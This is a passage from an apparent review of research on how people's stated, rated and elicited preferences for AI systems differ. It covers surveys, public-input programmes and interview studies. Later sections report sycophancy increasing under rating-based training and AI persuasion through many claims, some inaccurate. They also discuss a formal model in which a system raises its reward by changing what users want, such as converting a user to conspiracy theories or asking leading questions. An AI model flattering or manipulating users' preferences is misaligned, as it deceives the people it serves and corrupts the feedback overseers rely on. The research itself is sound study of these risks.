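However, the measures of the text were crude. A program measured "factual and informative" by counting numbers and capitalised words, and this count was almost unrelated to how factual people thought a reply was. So Chen and colleagues also tried a measure based on other people's opinions. They used scores from half the participants to build a profile of how factual, creative or safe people found each model's replies, then tested these profiles on the other half.

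This time the survey predicted the ratings. People who gave an attribute higher priority gave higher ratings to models that others considered strong on it. The average effect was 0.93 points, about ten times the earlier effect. When the researchers paired each priority with the models' profiles on a different attribute, the effect disappeared (−0.06). Some of the apparent mismatch between survey answers and ratings therefore came from poor measurement of the replies. The researchers added the full comparison of measures after writing their analysis plan, so it needs repeating on new data.

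An effect of this size still has little use for predicting individual choices. Chen and colleagues tested how often a model correctly predicted which of two replies a person would rate higher in a held-out conversation. Personal information raised accuracy by at most 0.13 percentage points, or about one more correct pair in 770. A better model of what people in general prefer raised accuracy by 1.11 points.

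The personal information included people's ratings from their other conversations, so past behaviour did not help much either. People differed consistently in how much they liked longer replies, but half had held six or fewer conversations, too few for a precise estimate. Chen and colleagues describe a similar problem with stated preferences in LiteraryTaste, a 2025 study by Chung and colleagues. Sixty readers described their tastes, then each chose between the texts in 100 pairs of creative writing. The descriptions were of limited use in modelling the choices.

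### The question the survey did not ask

The survey had no item about length, so we don't know whether people would have stated a preference for longer replies beforehand or whether only use can reveal it.

Participants did mention length when they later gave feedback on each conversation in their own words. Chen and colleagues used a set of rules to find explicit requests. The rules detected at least one request for longer or more detailed replies from 24% of participants, and for shorter replies from 7%. The rules missed most of the less direct requests, so the true shares are probably higher.

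People who had asked for shorter replies in earlier conversations gave length less weight in their ratings of later ones, and those who had asked for longer replies gave it more. An estimate based on all of a person's other conversations suggests that someone who asked for shorter replies every time would give length about six points less weight than someone who never mentioned it, enough to cancel the average preference for longer replies. People's survey priorities did not predict how much weight they gave length.

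The concrete statements therefore gave information about length that the general ones did not. Because participants made the requests after seeing replies, this result is consistent with the view that people need exposure to know what they prefer. It is equally consistent with the simpler explanation that the survey left out an important question. A researcher could test this by asking half the participants about length before they see any replies and the other half after their first conversation. If both sets of answers predicted later ratings equally well, people would not have needed exposure to know what length they preferred.

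Preferences also varied with the topic. When conversations were about controversial topics, length raised ratings by 1.7 points more than in other conversations, and people penalised refusals less. Neither a single survey answer nor an average of someone's ratings across all topics can capture this variation.

### The same people two years later

In September 2025, 530 of the PRISM participants returned for a second study, *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026). The share who used language models every day had risen from 5% to 32%. If people discover what they want by using AI, two years of use should have changed their preferences considerably.

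The wishes participants had stated in 2023 hardly changed. When they reread their own descriptions of how an AI system should behave, 92% agreed that these still reflected their preferences. Just under half edited the text, mostly in small ways. The only theme that became significantly more common was a desire for personalised guidance, which rose from 42% to 50%. This is evidence that people's general wishes are stable, but the test was not very strict, because people may stand by their own words when they see them again and might have written something different on a blank page.

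The participants then talked to four versions of a language model without knowing which was which. One was the generic model, and another was trained further on everyone's PRISM ratings. A third was also adapted to the participant's own ratings. The fourth had information about the participant written into its instructions. For some people this covered only demographics, while for others it included a summary of their stated wishes, past conversations and ratings.

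People saw the first reply from each of four versions. They chose the version adapted to their own ratings 32% of the time, the one trained on everyone's ratings 28.5%, the generic model 22%, and the one with only written information 18%. Random choices would give 25% for each.

Reply length could account for almost all of the disadvantage of the version with written information, so the result may not mean that people dislike what they say they want. That version gave the shortest replies, averaging 262 characters, compared with 306 from the generic model. Every 100 extra characters multiplied the odds that people would choose a reply by 1.57. By a rough calculation, being 44 characters shorter would reduce the odds to 0.82 of the generic model's, close to the observed 0.80. The type of information also mattered. In ratings of the whole conversation, conversations using fuller profiles averaged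 59 out of 100, about the same as the generic model, while those using demographics alone averaged 52.

The choices people made while using the AI were not very consistent either. After each set of conversations, participants both scored and ranked the four versions. Kirk and colleagues found that the scores and rankings gave the same favourite only 69% of the time, even though people gave both in the same sitting. The version participants spoke to first, or wrote to most, matched the one they said they preferred only about 30–39% of the time. Anyone using choices instead of survey answers therefore still has to decide which choices to count.

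### Values inferred from casual chats

*AI and My Values* (Yun, Su and Wang, 2026) compared people's questionnaire answers with what a language model inferred from their everyday conversations. Twenty people aged 20 to 29, recruited mainly through the researchers' networks, chatted with Day, a chatbot that ran on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. They sent an average of 159 messages over about three and a half weeks. Day's instructions were to act as a curious friend and did not mention values.

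The participants also completed Schwartz's 57-item questionnaire, which measures 19 values with three items each. A language model then used each person's chats to predict their answers to the same items, on a scale from 1 to 6.

The two sets of answers were identical 30% of the time and within one point of each other 64% of the time. Random answers would be within one point about 44% of the time if people used the whole scale equally. The population baseline can also come close on items that most people rate highly. For the value of developing one's own ideas, the model was within one point 75% of the time, but its chance-corrected agreement was only 0.01. The median chance-corrected agreement across the 19 values was 0.26.

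Each participant then saw two unlabelled charts of their values, one from the questionnaire and one from the chats. Fifteen of the 20 thought the questionnaire's chart represented them better. They may have recognised it more easily because it came from their own answers.

Some of the five who preferred the other chart found fault with the questionnaire or with their own answers. One had misread several questions. Another said she had tended to pick the middle of the scale and would be more opinionated if she did it again. A third thought the model had done best on the items that had made him think "this one depends". In these cases, a mismatch could come from the wording or from a habit of answering rather than from a hidden preference.

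The model also made mistakes. One man gave himself a 5 for wanting his country to be secure and stable, but the model gave him a 2 because the subject had never come up in his chats. It took another participant's lunch of a cheap but good kebab as evidence that he didn't care about wealth. One woman rated her concern for nature at 5 and the model gave her a 2, but she decided that the difference was fair because the questionnaire and the chats had measured different things: she cared about nature but did little to protect it.

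People's reactions to the model's answers do not show which source was right. The man who valued a stable country began to doubt his own answer after reading the model's explanation, even though that explanation was based only on his silence. Yun and colleagues see this as a sign that a fluent explanation can persuade people to defer to a machine.

In another test, a language model answered personal and political questions in each participant's voice, and participants rated how much the answers sounded like them. Ratings averaged 77% of the way up the scale when the model used a month of the participant's chats, 73% when it used only their 19 scores from a questionnaire that took about 20 minutes, and 51% when it used random values. The chats also gave the model examples of how each person wrote, which may explain their small advantage over the questionnaire.

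### Criteria drift

Survey answers and later judgements can also differ because people revise their grading standards as they grade a system's outputs, a process Shankar and colleagues (2024) call criteria drift.

Suppose Ruth is grading 20 replies to tenants drafted by the assistant. Before she starts, she writes down that a good reply is polite and under 100 words. The first draft promises a tenant a refund, but she passes it because it meets both standards. The sixth promises that a plumber will come on Friday, but she hasn't booked one. She fails it and adds a rule against making promises on her behalf, which means the first draft should have failed too.

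Her original list was honest but incomplete, and her first grade is no better a guide to what she wants than the list was. If a program treated all 20 grades as following one standard, it would learn a mixture of her old and new rules.

Showing her the early drafts again at the end would help. If she now fails the ones that make promises and passes the others, her standard has changed. If her grades change in no clear pattern, they are probably noisy, like some of the answers about kidney patients.

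Regrading can't show whether the new standard is better, however. Ruth probably always objected to promises she couldn't keep, and the sixth draft reminded her. But suppose nearly all the drafts have about 150 words and she gradually stops enforcing her limit of 100. She may have learned that a good reply needs more space, or she may have got used to what the assistant produces. To find out, a researcher could give another group the same drafts cut to 80 words and see whether their limit falls.

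Participants took the PRISM survey before their conversations, so a change in their standards could explain part of the mismatch between their survey answers and their ratings. The stable stated preferences in PRISM-X don't rule this out, because someone can want "concise" replies for two years while changing their mind about how long a concise reply should be.

### When people reward flattery

Flattery is a good reason to doubt that people's choices while using an AI system always show what they really want, because a system can earn higher ratings by flattering people without serving them better.

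In PRISM-X, training on people's ratings made the models more sycophantic. Kirk and colleagues used another language model, GPT-5.4, to score conversations from 1 to 10 for excessive agreement, undeserved flattery and avoidance of disagreement. The two models trained on ratings scored half a point higher than the others. Each extra point of sycophancy was associated with a rating 2.25 points higher out of 100, after accounting for length and three other traits. Giving specific, tailored answers had about twice as large an effect on ratings.

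In a free-text box in the original survey, some PRISM participants wrote that an AI system should challenge their biased views or should not become an echo chamber. Only 332 people used the box, and they wrote about many different subjects. Neither paper reports whether the people who asked to be challenged later rewarded agreement.

Suppose a tenant complains about damp and Ruth drafts a reply blaming him for keeping the windows shut. One assistant tells her the reply is firm and professional. Another warns her that the damp may come from the building and suggests an inspection first. She prefers the first assistant and rates it higher. A month later, a surveyor finds a leaking gutter, and she wishes she had listened to the second. Her rating accurately recorded what she liked at the time, but she would have changed her mind if she had known about the leak.

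In the original PRISM paper, Kirk and colleagues point out that preferences in general can conflict with a person's own interests when the person is short-sighted or lacks information. Ratings are especially vulnerable to this because people often have to judge a reply by how it looks. Chen and colleagues cite earlier research in which people judged assertive answers more factual than they were. In the PRISM data, people also perceived longer replies as more factual, but the analysis did not measure the replies' accuracy.

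The survey answer is not necessarily the true preference. One participant in the study by Yun and colleagues said that people can use survey answers to make themselves feel better. Someone who says he wants an AI system to challenge him may be describing the person he would like to be. He may also have good reason to want comfort instead of criticism after a bad day. Some of what GPT-5.4 scored as flattery may also have been ordinary warmth. Its scores were consistent when the researchers repeated the scoring, but the same error could have occurred each time.

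A fairer way to decide between the two answers is to ask people again once they know more. Participants could rate two replies, learn which one contained bad advice, and then rate them again. They could also return after a few weeks to say which assistant they would want to keep. If they still chose the flattering one, the choice would be hard to dismiss as momentary appeal. The PRISM-X sessions averaged 52 minutes, and the researchers did not measure whether sycophancy harms people in the long run, though they warn that it may.

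## Public-input programmes: asking whole populations about AI

A company that sells an assistant like Ruth's has to choose default settings for everyone before most of them have used it. Whether the assistant should delete messages without asking depends on how many people want that, so predicting Ruth's preference accurately doesn't help much. Companies and academic researchers have asked groups of 500 to more than a million people about AI. Some asked everyone the same questions, while others used votes, rankings or interviews.

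### Why shared questions suit large groups

To estimate a share, a researcher needs a sample that represents a known population and a question that everyone in the sample answers. If n people chosen at random answer a question, and a share p say yes, the 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √[p(1 − p) / n]

For 1,000 people and an even split, this is 3.1 percentage points.

Suppose an AI interviewer talks to the same 1,000 people but brings up deletion only with the 200 who complain about a full inbox. With 200 answers, the margin of error for an even split grows to 6.9 points. A larger problem is that these 200 people don't represent the full 1,000. If 80% of them want automatic deletion and 40% of the others do, the true share is 0.2 × 80% + 0.8 × 40% = 48%. The interviews would give an estimate of about 80%, and interviewing a million people the same way would not correct the error.

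The interviewer could correct this by also asking a random tenth of the other 800 and counting each of their answers ten times. The estimate would then be right on average, but its margin would be about 9 points. It is simpler to ask everyone. (Adaptive tests can compare people who got different items, but only if the items have known difficulties.)

For the Anthropic Public Record, the polling company YouGov asked 51,993 Americans the same questions in November and December 2025. Anthropic (2026) reports a national margin of error of ±0.6 points, whereas a simple random sample of that size would have a margin of ±0.43 points. Much of the difference probably arises because YouGov aimed for about 1,000 people in most states regardless of population, then weighted the answers to match the country. The weighted sample is about as precise as a simple random sample half its size. This design lets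 Anthropic compare states, though the margin in Wyoming is ±9.1 points.

The margin of error covers only chance differences between samples. The respondents came from YouGov's online panel, and weighting by age or education can't correct for every difference between people who join a panel and people who don't.

### Surveys and forced choices

Researchers can use existing surveys to test a model. Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, collected 2,556 multiple-choice questions from the Pew Research Center's global surveys and the World Values Survey into a dataset called GlobalOpinionQA. They asked one of Anthropic's models each question and compared the probability it gave to each option with the share of people in each country who had chosen that option.

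Their measure of similarity is one minus the Jensen-Shannon distance. If P is the model's distribution of answers, Q is a country's and M is the average of the two, the distance is

√[½ Σ P log₂(P/M) + ½ Σ Q log₂(Q/M)]

Similarity ranges from 0, for distributions with no answers in common, to 1, for identical distributions. One question asked whether a good democracy or a strong economy was more important. The model gave the economy a probability of 1.35%, while 41.2% of Americans and 83.1% of Russians chose it. Treating these as the only two options, the model's similarity to Americans is 0.55 and its similarity to Russians is 0.22. Across all the questions, the model's answers were closest to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries.

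The survey data also showed that the model stereotyped Russians. By default, it assigned a 0.8% probability to the answer that sex between unmarried adults is morally unacceptable. When the researchers asked how someone from Russia would answer, the figure rose to 73.9%, but only about 31% of Russians had given that answer. Asking the questions in Russian did not make the model's answers most similar to those of Russians.

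Durmus and colleagues warn that the surveys were not designed for language models and that national averages hide disagreement within countries. The opinions people hold may also differ from those they want an AI system to express. A Russian who puts the economy first, for example, may still want an assistant to stay neutral. The PRISM participants disagreed widely about whether an AI system should reflect their own values.

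The Moral Machine, an online experiment, asked more directly what a machine should do. Participants saw 13 dilemmas in which a self-driving car could stay on course or swerve, with different people dying in each case. The researchers varied features such as the people's age, fitness and social status. *Normative uncertainty and societal preferences* reports 1.3 million respondents from 233 countries and territories. Its own analysis uses only the 51,122 who answered all 13 dilemmas and took part only once.

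The Moral Machine went viral, and its participants chose to take part. The margin of error for a random sample of 1.3 million people, which would be below 0.1 percentage points, therefore doesn't apply to its results. If people who enjoy its puzzles judge them differently from people who don't, more volunteers won't remove the bias.

The forced choice also limited what participants could express, since someone who thought that age should be irrelevant still had to choose whom to save. *Trolleys, crashes, and perception* notes that the researchers acknowledged their dilemmas assumed certainty about who was on the road and who would die. Even a perfect measurement of preferences might not settle policy. According to *How does the method change what we measure?*, such studies are not meant as a blueprint for cars, and a German government commission ruled out considering people's individual characteristics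 in such dilemmas.

### Statements written by participants

Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) let participants in *Collective Constitutional AI* add to the list of questions. They recruited 1,002 American adults to match the population by age, gender, income and region, but excluded people with no familiarity with generative AI because pilot tests without this filter had produced poor data. The sample therefore represents Americans who already knew something about the technology.

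Participants used Polis, a website where people vote on one another's statements. They could agree, disagree or pass on statements such as "The AI should not say racist or sexist things", and after 30 votes they could add their own. The researchers started with 21 statements, and participants added 1,127 more and cast 38,252 votes, about 38 each (the paper gives 34). The researchers then removed duplicates, nonsense and proposals that could not be carried out through training, such as reporting crimes, which left 275 statements.

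This method combines open-ended answers with common questions, but each statement receives few votes. If the votes had been evenly divided among the 275 statements, each would have received about 139, giving a margin of error of about 8 percentage points. Statements that participants added late had fewer people left to vote on them.

Huang and colleagues selected statements by their support in each of two groups of participants, rather than by their overall support. A program formed the groups from participants' voting patterns, and one was nearly twice as large as the other. Each statement's score was the share who agreed in the first group multiplied by the share who agreed in the second. Suppose everyone in the larger group and 60% of the smaller one agree with a statement. Its overall support is 86%, but its score is only 1.00 × 0.60 = 0.60. A statement with 86% support in both groups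 scores 0.86 × 0.86 = 0.74. The cut-off was 0.723, so only the second statement would be included. The researchers set the cut-off to give 95 separate ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's list of principles.

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that the process still amounts to a kind of majority rule. The score protects the smaller of the two groups, but not a minority spread across both. If a tenth of each group supports something that everyone else rejects, its score is 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01.

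Participants generally agreed with one another, partly because some statements were vague. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024) gives the example "The AI should always do the right thing", which two people can both vote for while wanting opposite behaviour.

Their alternative, moral graph elicitation, starts from a particular situation. They recruited 500 Americans who matched the population by age, sex and politics. Each participant picked one of three requests to a chatbot, such as a Christian girl's question about having an abortion. GPT-4 then interviewed them about what the chatbot should consider. If someone replied with a slogan, GPT-4 could ask what they had paid attention to when they faced a similar choice. It summarised the answers on a "values card", which the person could edit.

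Participants then read three stories, also written by GPT-4, in which someone moved from one value to another. They voted on whether that person had become wiser. When a majority voted yes, the researchers added a link between the two values for that type of situation. The resulting graph had 85 values and 100 links. The researchers identified the top values with PageRank, which ranks a value highly if other highly ranked values lead to it.

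The interviews were adaptive, but participants voted on shared stories, so the researchers could count the votes. With 500 people voting on three stories each, the 100 links received an average of at most 15 votes, which gives a margin of error of about 25 percentage points. The result for any single link is therefore weak evidence, even if the overall pattern is informative.

The stories may also have influenced the votes. The researchers told GPT-4 to make each change of values look like a plausible gain in wisdom, and they acknowledge that a convincing story could sway people.

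In Klingefjord and colleagues' study of moral graph elicitation, 89% of participants felt well represented afterwards. The researchers also ran two Polis exercises with comparable samples, and participants rated moral graph elicitation higher on every legitimacy question that applied to both. It matters that people accept a process when its results will affect everyone, but their acceptance doesn't show that the results would improve a model. The researchers had not finished training a model on the graph when they published.

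### From public input to a model's behaviour

Huang and colleagues did train a model. They reworded the chosen statements as instructions, so that "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". In Constitutional AI, a language model uses a list of such principles, called a constitution, to choose between two replies. These choices replace some of the human comparisons used in training.

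The researchers trained one model on the public constitution and another on Anthropic's, keeping everything else the same. The two constitutions shared about half their ideas.

| Test | Public constitution | Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge and language questions | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| School maths | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Helpfulness, rated by people (Elo) | 6.0 ± 9.1 | 8.0 ± 9.2 |
| Social bias in nine categories | Lower in all nine | Higher in all nine |

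The models also gave different kinds of answers. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, the model with the public constitution explained the evidence, while the other refused to answer. But the public model declined more often to give opinions on political questions. The two models' harmlessness ratings differed by 22 Elo points, equivalent to one model winning about 53% of comparisons. It is unclear which model did better, because the score is labelled harmlessness in the text and harmfulness in the results table.

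The experiment shows that changing the constitution can change a model, but it doesn't isolate the effect of consulting the public. The two constitutions also differed in style. For example, the researchers removed repeated ideas from the public version, while Anthropic's used the word "harmless" six times. Employees might have reduced bias just as much by writing a new list. A stronger test would compare several constitutions from different public samples with several written by staff. Researchers would also need to check whether models obey each principle. *C3AI* (2025) noted that nobody had yet done this for constitutional models.

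In OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), people judged replies, and researchers tried to infer general rules from their judgements. About 1,000 people in 19 countries each reviewed 5 to 20 prompts on subjects where the best reply was debatable. They ranked four replies to each prompt and explained their choices. Participants had to be able to read English. The method exposed them to sample replies, but OpenAI chose the prompts in advance, so they could not raise other subjects.

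OpenAI compared these rankings with its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave. It had a reasoning model, GPT-5 Thinking, rank the same replies according to the document. People's rankings matched the model's about 80% of the time. Disagreements were concentrated in political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

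The 80% is hard to interpret without knowing how often participants agreed with one another. If two participants also agreed about 80% of the time, the ranker matched a participant's views as well as another participant would. OpenAI also cautions that a different model might interpret the Model Spec differently, and that earlier training on human preferences probably influenced the one used here.

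The researchers looked for changes that would reduce the disagreements. In one approach, a reasoning model proposed new wording and tested whether it brought the rankings closer to people's. In the other, a researcher proposed changes after reading the answers, and a model checked whether participants' explanations supported them. Only the researcher noticed that people wanted the system to recognise indirect signs of suicidal intent.

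OpenAI then reviewed the proposals internally, adopting some, postponing others and rejecting the rest. It didn't ask participants whether the final proposals reflected what they meant. Participants had also judged each case separately, but someone might accept a persuasive political message written for one user and still object to a system that writes millions of them. When OpenAI published the results, the changes had not yet appeared in the Model Spec, so OpenAI could not yet measure their effect on a model. In March 2026, OpenAI still listed collective alignment among the ways it gathers public feedback.

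### Worries people mention and worries they tick

Anthropic began using an AI interviewer in 2025. After a test with 1,250 professionals, Anthropic invited everyone with a Claude account to an interview during one week in December. *What 81,000 people want from AI* (Anthropic, 2026) reports on the resulting 80,508 interviews, held in 70 languages. The interviewer asked everyone a set list of questions and adapted its follow-ups to their answers. Claude then sorted the answers into categories.

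The follow-ups sometimes changed what a person seemed to want. Many people began by talking about productivity, but when the interviewer asked what greater productivity would make possible, they talked about their lives outside work. Someone who first wanted help with email might turn out to want more time with family. This gives a fuller picture of each person but makes the totals harder to interpret. If the interviewer pressed some people harder than others, the share who wanted free time would partly reflect that difference.

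Anthropic's interviews and its fixed survey overlapped in time, and both covered fears about jobs:

| | AI-led interviews | Fixed survey |
|---|---|---|
| People | 80,508 Claude users worldwide | 51,993 Americans |
| Format | Open question about unwelcome ways AI could develop | List of 20 possible harms |
| Worried about jobs | 22.3% | 64% |

The difference in who took part explains some of the gap, but probably not most of it. Among North American interviewees, 24.6% raised the worry about jobs and the economy, while 54% of survey respondents who used AI at work every day were worried about job loss. These groups are more alike, though not identical, but the gap between them is still 29 percentage points.

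The format probably accounts for much of the rest. Interviewees had to think of job loss unprompted, after describing what they hoped AI would do, and they raised 2.3 concerns on average. Survey respondents saw job loss on a list, and Anthropic counted anyone who was at least "somewhat worried". The interviews therefore measure how many people thought of job loss themselves, while the survey measures how many were worried once reminded of it. Someone who complained about false information in the interview may be just as worried about losing her job.

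### Using interviews to write the survey

In a mixed design, researchers first hold open interviews with a varied group of people to find out which topics matter to them. They then turn those topics into a fixed survey of clearly worded questions and give it to a representative sample to count how many people share each concern.

The first stage can be fairly small. If a share p of people would mention a topic, the chance that at least one of n randomly chosen interviewees does so is

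1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

A topic that 2% of people would raise has an 87% chance of coming up in 100 interviews and a 98% chance in 200. But if the researcher interviews only people who already use AI, topics that matter mainly to non-users may never come up.

Anthropic's 2025 survey started in November, too early to draw on the company's December interviews, but Anthropic plans to repeat the survey, and a later version could use the interview findings. For example, 10.8% of interviewees worried that AI was too agreeable, and 11.7% that it was too restricted. Fixed questions could show how common these worries are among people who don't use Claude.

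A survey can also ask people an open question before showing them the list. The researcher would then know how many people mention job loss and how many tick it, without comparing two different populations. Another open question at the end could catch concerns missing from the list.

### Errors in sorting free answers

Before anyone can count open-ended answers, a person or program has to sort them into categories, and mistakes at this stage affect the totals. Let p be the share of people who really voiced a worry, s the share of those people whom the program identifies, and f the share of everyone else whom it includes by mistake. The program will then report

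p × s + (1 − p) × f

Suppose 20% of people voiced a worry about jobs. A program that identifies 90% of them and wrongly includes 5% of the others will report 18% + 4% = 22%, which is close to the true figure. The same error rates would distort the estimate much more for a rare worry. If only 2% of people voiced it, the program would report 1.8% + 4.9% = 6.7%, more than three times the true figure.

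Errors can also create false differences between groups. Suppose 20% of people in each of two regions voiced the worry, but the program identifies 95% of them in one region's language and 75% in the other's. If it still wrongly includes 5% of the people who didn't voice the worry, it will report 23% for one region and 19% for the other. Anthropic's interviews show a gap of about six points on this worry between North America and Latin America and the Caribbean. Researchers have to check the program's accuracy in each language to know how much of a gap like that is real.

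If they know the error rates, they can correct the total:

p = (reported share − f) / (s − f)

In the first example, this gives (0.22 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05) = 0.20, which is the true share. But researchers have to estimate the error rates, usually by having people read some of the transcripts. If people read 500 transcripts chosen at random, and 100 contain the worry and 400 don't, the estimates of s and f will have margins of error of about 6 and 2 percentage points.

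With 80,000 interviews, the sampling margin for a share of 20% is about 0.3 points. Uncertainty about s and f raises the margin to about 2.5 points after the correction. A fixed question put to 1,000 randomly chosen people would be about as precise.

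## When questioning changes the preference

Ruth has to decide how much email her assistant may delete. One interviewer starts with messages she has missed, hears about the fine, and asks what else she couldn't risk losing. Another asks how many hours a week she spends on email and what she would do with that time instead. Suppose she would want the assistant to delete nothing after the first interview, but would want a clear inbox every night after the second. Neither interviewer tells her anything false or recommends a setting. After either interview, the company can sell her an assistant that does what she asked for, and she will be satisfied.

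The argument behind this example has three steps:

1. People form some preferences while answering questions.
2. An adaptive questioner chooses what they think about as they answer.
3. So a system that asks questions and acts on the answers could produce the preferences it then satisfies.

The conclusion also depends on the unstated premise that what people think about during an interview changes what they want afterwards. Even then, the conclusion is only that this could happen. How likely it is depends partly on whether the system scores better when people's preferences change.

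### How well the premises hold up

Evidence that people form preferences while answering goes beyond the laboratory work on arbitrary prices. Kanwal and Tran review research showing that after people choose between two options, they often value the chosen one more and the rejected one less. Later studies found that this happens mostly when the original preference was weak or uncertain. Ruth's new view on nightly deletion could easily shift in this way.

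This could be a particular problem for adaptive questions, because the close comparisons that efficient programs tend to select may also be the most likely to change a person's preferences. None of the studies described here tested this.

Some preferences, however, form before questioning begins. The PRISM participants' general wishes hardly changed in two years, and people gave nearly the same answers to the easy kidney cases every time.

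When people can only pick from a list, an adaptive questioner chooses what they think about, almost by definition. People have more freedom when the questions are open-ended. Ruth, for example, can answer a question about her working hours by bringing up the fine.

The unstated premise that questioning leaves preferences unchanged has the least evidence behind it. The GATE experiment found no overall shift in people's judgements, but its check would have missed changes in opposite directions that cancelled out.

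### Changing answers without changing wants

Some researchers have deliberately influenced people's answers to make them easier for an algorithm to learn from. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, studied reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the method of training on human comparisons used for InstructGPT. The algorithm has to assume how people decide between two clips, and if the assumption is wrong, it may learn the wrong scores.

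Participants learned the rules of a game in which a vehicle crosses a grid, then compared pairs of short paths. In one version of the rules, each move subtracts 1 point, each coin adds 1 and reaching the goal adds 50. Suppose the vehicle starts six moves from the goal. Path A collects two coins in three moves and ends nine moves from the goal. Path B goes three moves straight towards the goal.

Path A scores −1 during the clip and path B scores −3, so someone who counts the points in the clip prefers A. But the best possible total starting with A is −1 − 9 + 50 = 40, and starting with B it is −3 − 3 + 50 = 44, so someone who judges the driver's decisions prefers B. Most algorithms assume that people count the points in the clip. If people chose B, such an algorithm would treat the choice as evidence that coins are worth avoiding.

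The researchers tried to move people towards each way of judging:

| What the researchers changed | People per group | More counting of points? | More judging of decisions? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Showed the relevant number for each path | 39–43 | Yes | Yes |
| Taught people to calculate it | 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Taught it, then switched to a different game | 10 | Yes | No |
| Reworded the question | 9 | Yes | Not significantly |

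The researchers didn't tell people to use the numbers they showed them. They also reworded the question only slightly. The neutral version was "Which path do you prefer?", and the alternatives asked which path had "better immediate outcomes" or reflected "better decision-making".

In another version, tunnels moved the vehicle to a random place. The researchers asked "Which path do you prefer to start with?" to make people think about where the vehicle would end up. The question did not significantly increase judgments based on where it ended up, but it made people's answers fit the decision-based model better. So even careful designers can't always predict how a question will affect people's answers.

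These experiments show that an interface can change people's answers, but not that it can change what they want. All the participants had learned what earned points, and the researchers intended to change only how participants used that knowledge to compare paths. Similarly, Ruth might choose one draft when asked which she prefers and another when asked which would bring fewer complaints this week, without her wishes changing.

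To tell whether questioning changed people's preferences or only their answers, a researcher could later ask every group the same neutral question. If the groups then agree, only their answers had changed. If they still differ, their preferences may have changed too. A researcher can correct for a misleading question, but if people really changed their minds, it is unclear whether the system should follow the old preference or the new one.

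People can also change their answers on purpose. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite research in which annotators sometimes overrode their own judgement because they believed their answers would train an AI system.

### From persuasion to neutral questions

There is much stronger evidence that AI systems can change opinions when someone instructs them to. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes, and rated it again.

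In the first two experiments, the AI systems raised agreement by about 14 points more than a chat about a neutral subject did. The figure for debaters who had competed internationally and then practised against the AI was 9.7 points. Of the people who initially opposed a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to an AI system.

The AI systems' advantage seems to have come from how much information they supplied. They made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited them to messages of human length and speed, the systems made about 12 claims and were no more persuasive than the practised debaters. Inaccurate claims were about as strongly associated with persuasion as accurate ones.

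A neutral interviewer doesn't argue for a position or supply dozens of claims, so 14 points is not a reasonable estimate of its influence. The human persuaders' results don't suggest that questions are especially powerful either. In 71% of their conversations, they reported relying more on stories, the other person's values, or open questions and careful listening than on facts, and these conversations were no more persuasive than the fact-based ones. But that 71% combines questions with other techniques, and every persuader had a position to promote, so the result can't show what neutral questions do.

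The line between asking and persuading is also not always clear. The question "How would you feel if the assistant deleted a notice like the one you were fined over?" suggests that the assistant might delete such a notice. An interviewer that asks several questions like this has made a case for caution. People may also be easier to influence about an assistant's settings than about a public policy they have discussed for years. The size of these effects in ordinary interviews is unknown.

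In September 2026, 5 to 10 months after the conversations, the researchers asked participants for their opinions again. About 69% of those in the first three experiments (2,782 people) replied. Among them, the AI systems' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. In the fourth experiment, an AI system had increased donations to a charity by about 21 pence out of a £1 bonus, compared with 7 pence for professional fundraisers. Neither effect was detectable about four and a half months later.

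This decay is reassuring about people's opinions, but a model trained on answers from the day of the interview will keep the full shift after most of it has worn off in the people themselves.

### When changing people raises the score

A system trained to satisfy people may do better by changing what satisfies them. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, study this with a mathematical model. In the usual model, a reward function R scores each action in the same way throughout. In theirs, the score also depends on θ, the person's current state of mind, which the system's actions can change. One possible aim is to maximise the total of the person's scores at each moment:

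R with θ₀ + R with θ₁ + R with θ₂ + …

In their example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories. He hates them at first and scores them −100, but seeing them makes him a believer, and from then on he scores them +100. Three rounds of conspiracy theories therefore total −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, while leaving him alone scores 0. A system that maximizes this total over at least three rounds will convert him. Under his original preferences, the same three rounds would total −300.

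Carroll and colleagues compare eight aims, and the choice between them determines what happens to Bob:

| Whose judgement counts | Show him conspiracy theories? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Bob's at each moment | Yes, given three rounds | Rewards changing him |
| Bob's at the end | Yes, even for one round | Ignores his earlier objections |
| Bob's at the start | No | Can lock in bad preferences |
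| Bob's as it would have developed without the system | No | Gives up on helping him improve on that |
| Bob's at each moment, with no influence allowed | No | May allow almost no action |
| Bob's now, looking one round ahead | No | Still permits some influence, such as clickbait |
| One version of Bob's that the designer picks | Depends on the choice | Someone has to decide which is right |
| Every possible Bob's, with none worse off than if the system did nothing | No | Often allows only inaction |

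Relying on Bob's starting preferences doesn't fully prevent influence. In another example, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would dislike a poet's life once he had it. A system that serves his original ambition will push him into a life he no longer wants.

In this model, a question is another action that can change θ. Suppose Ruth wants replies to tenants to be under 100 words, but the assistant's drafts are about 150 words long. The assistant could learn to write shorter drafts, or it could ask her, "Do you want tenants to have to write back for missing details?" If the question makes her accept longer replies, her ratings will rise without any improvement in the drafts.

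An interviewer's incentive to do this depends on how its developers built it. A halving program assumes that Ruth's limit stays the same whatever it asks, so it can influence her only by accident. An interviewer trained by trial and error on people's later ratings could learn to raise those ratings by asking leading questions, even if nobody intended it to. One rewarded for predicting later answers could similarly learn to make people more predictable. The simulated users in the Pep study had fixed preferences, so training on them could not reward influence, but similar training with real people could.

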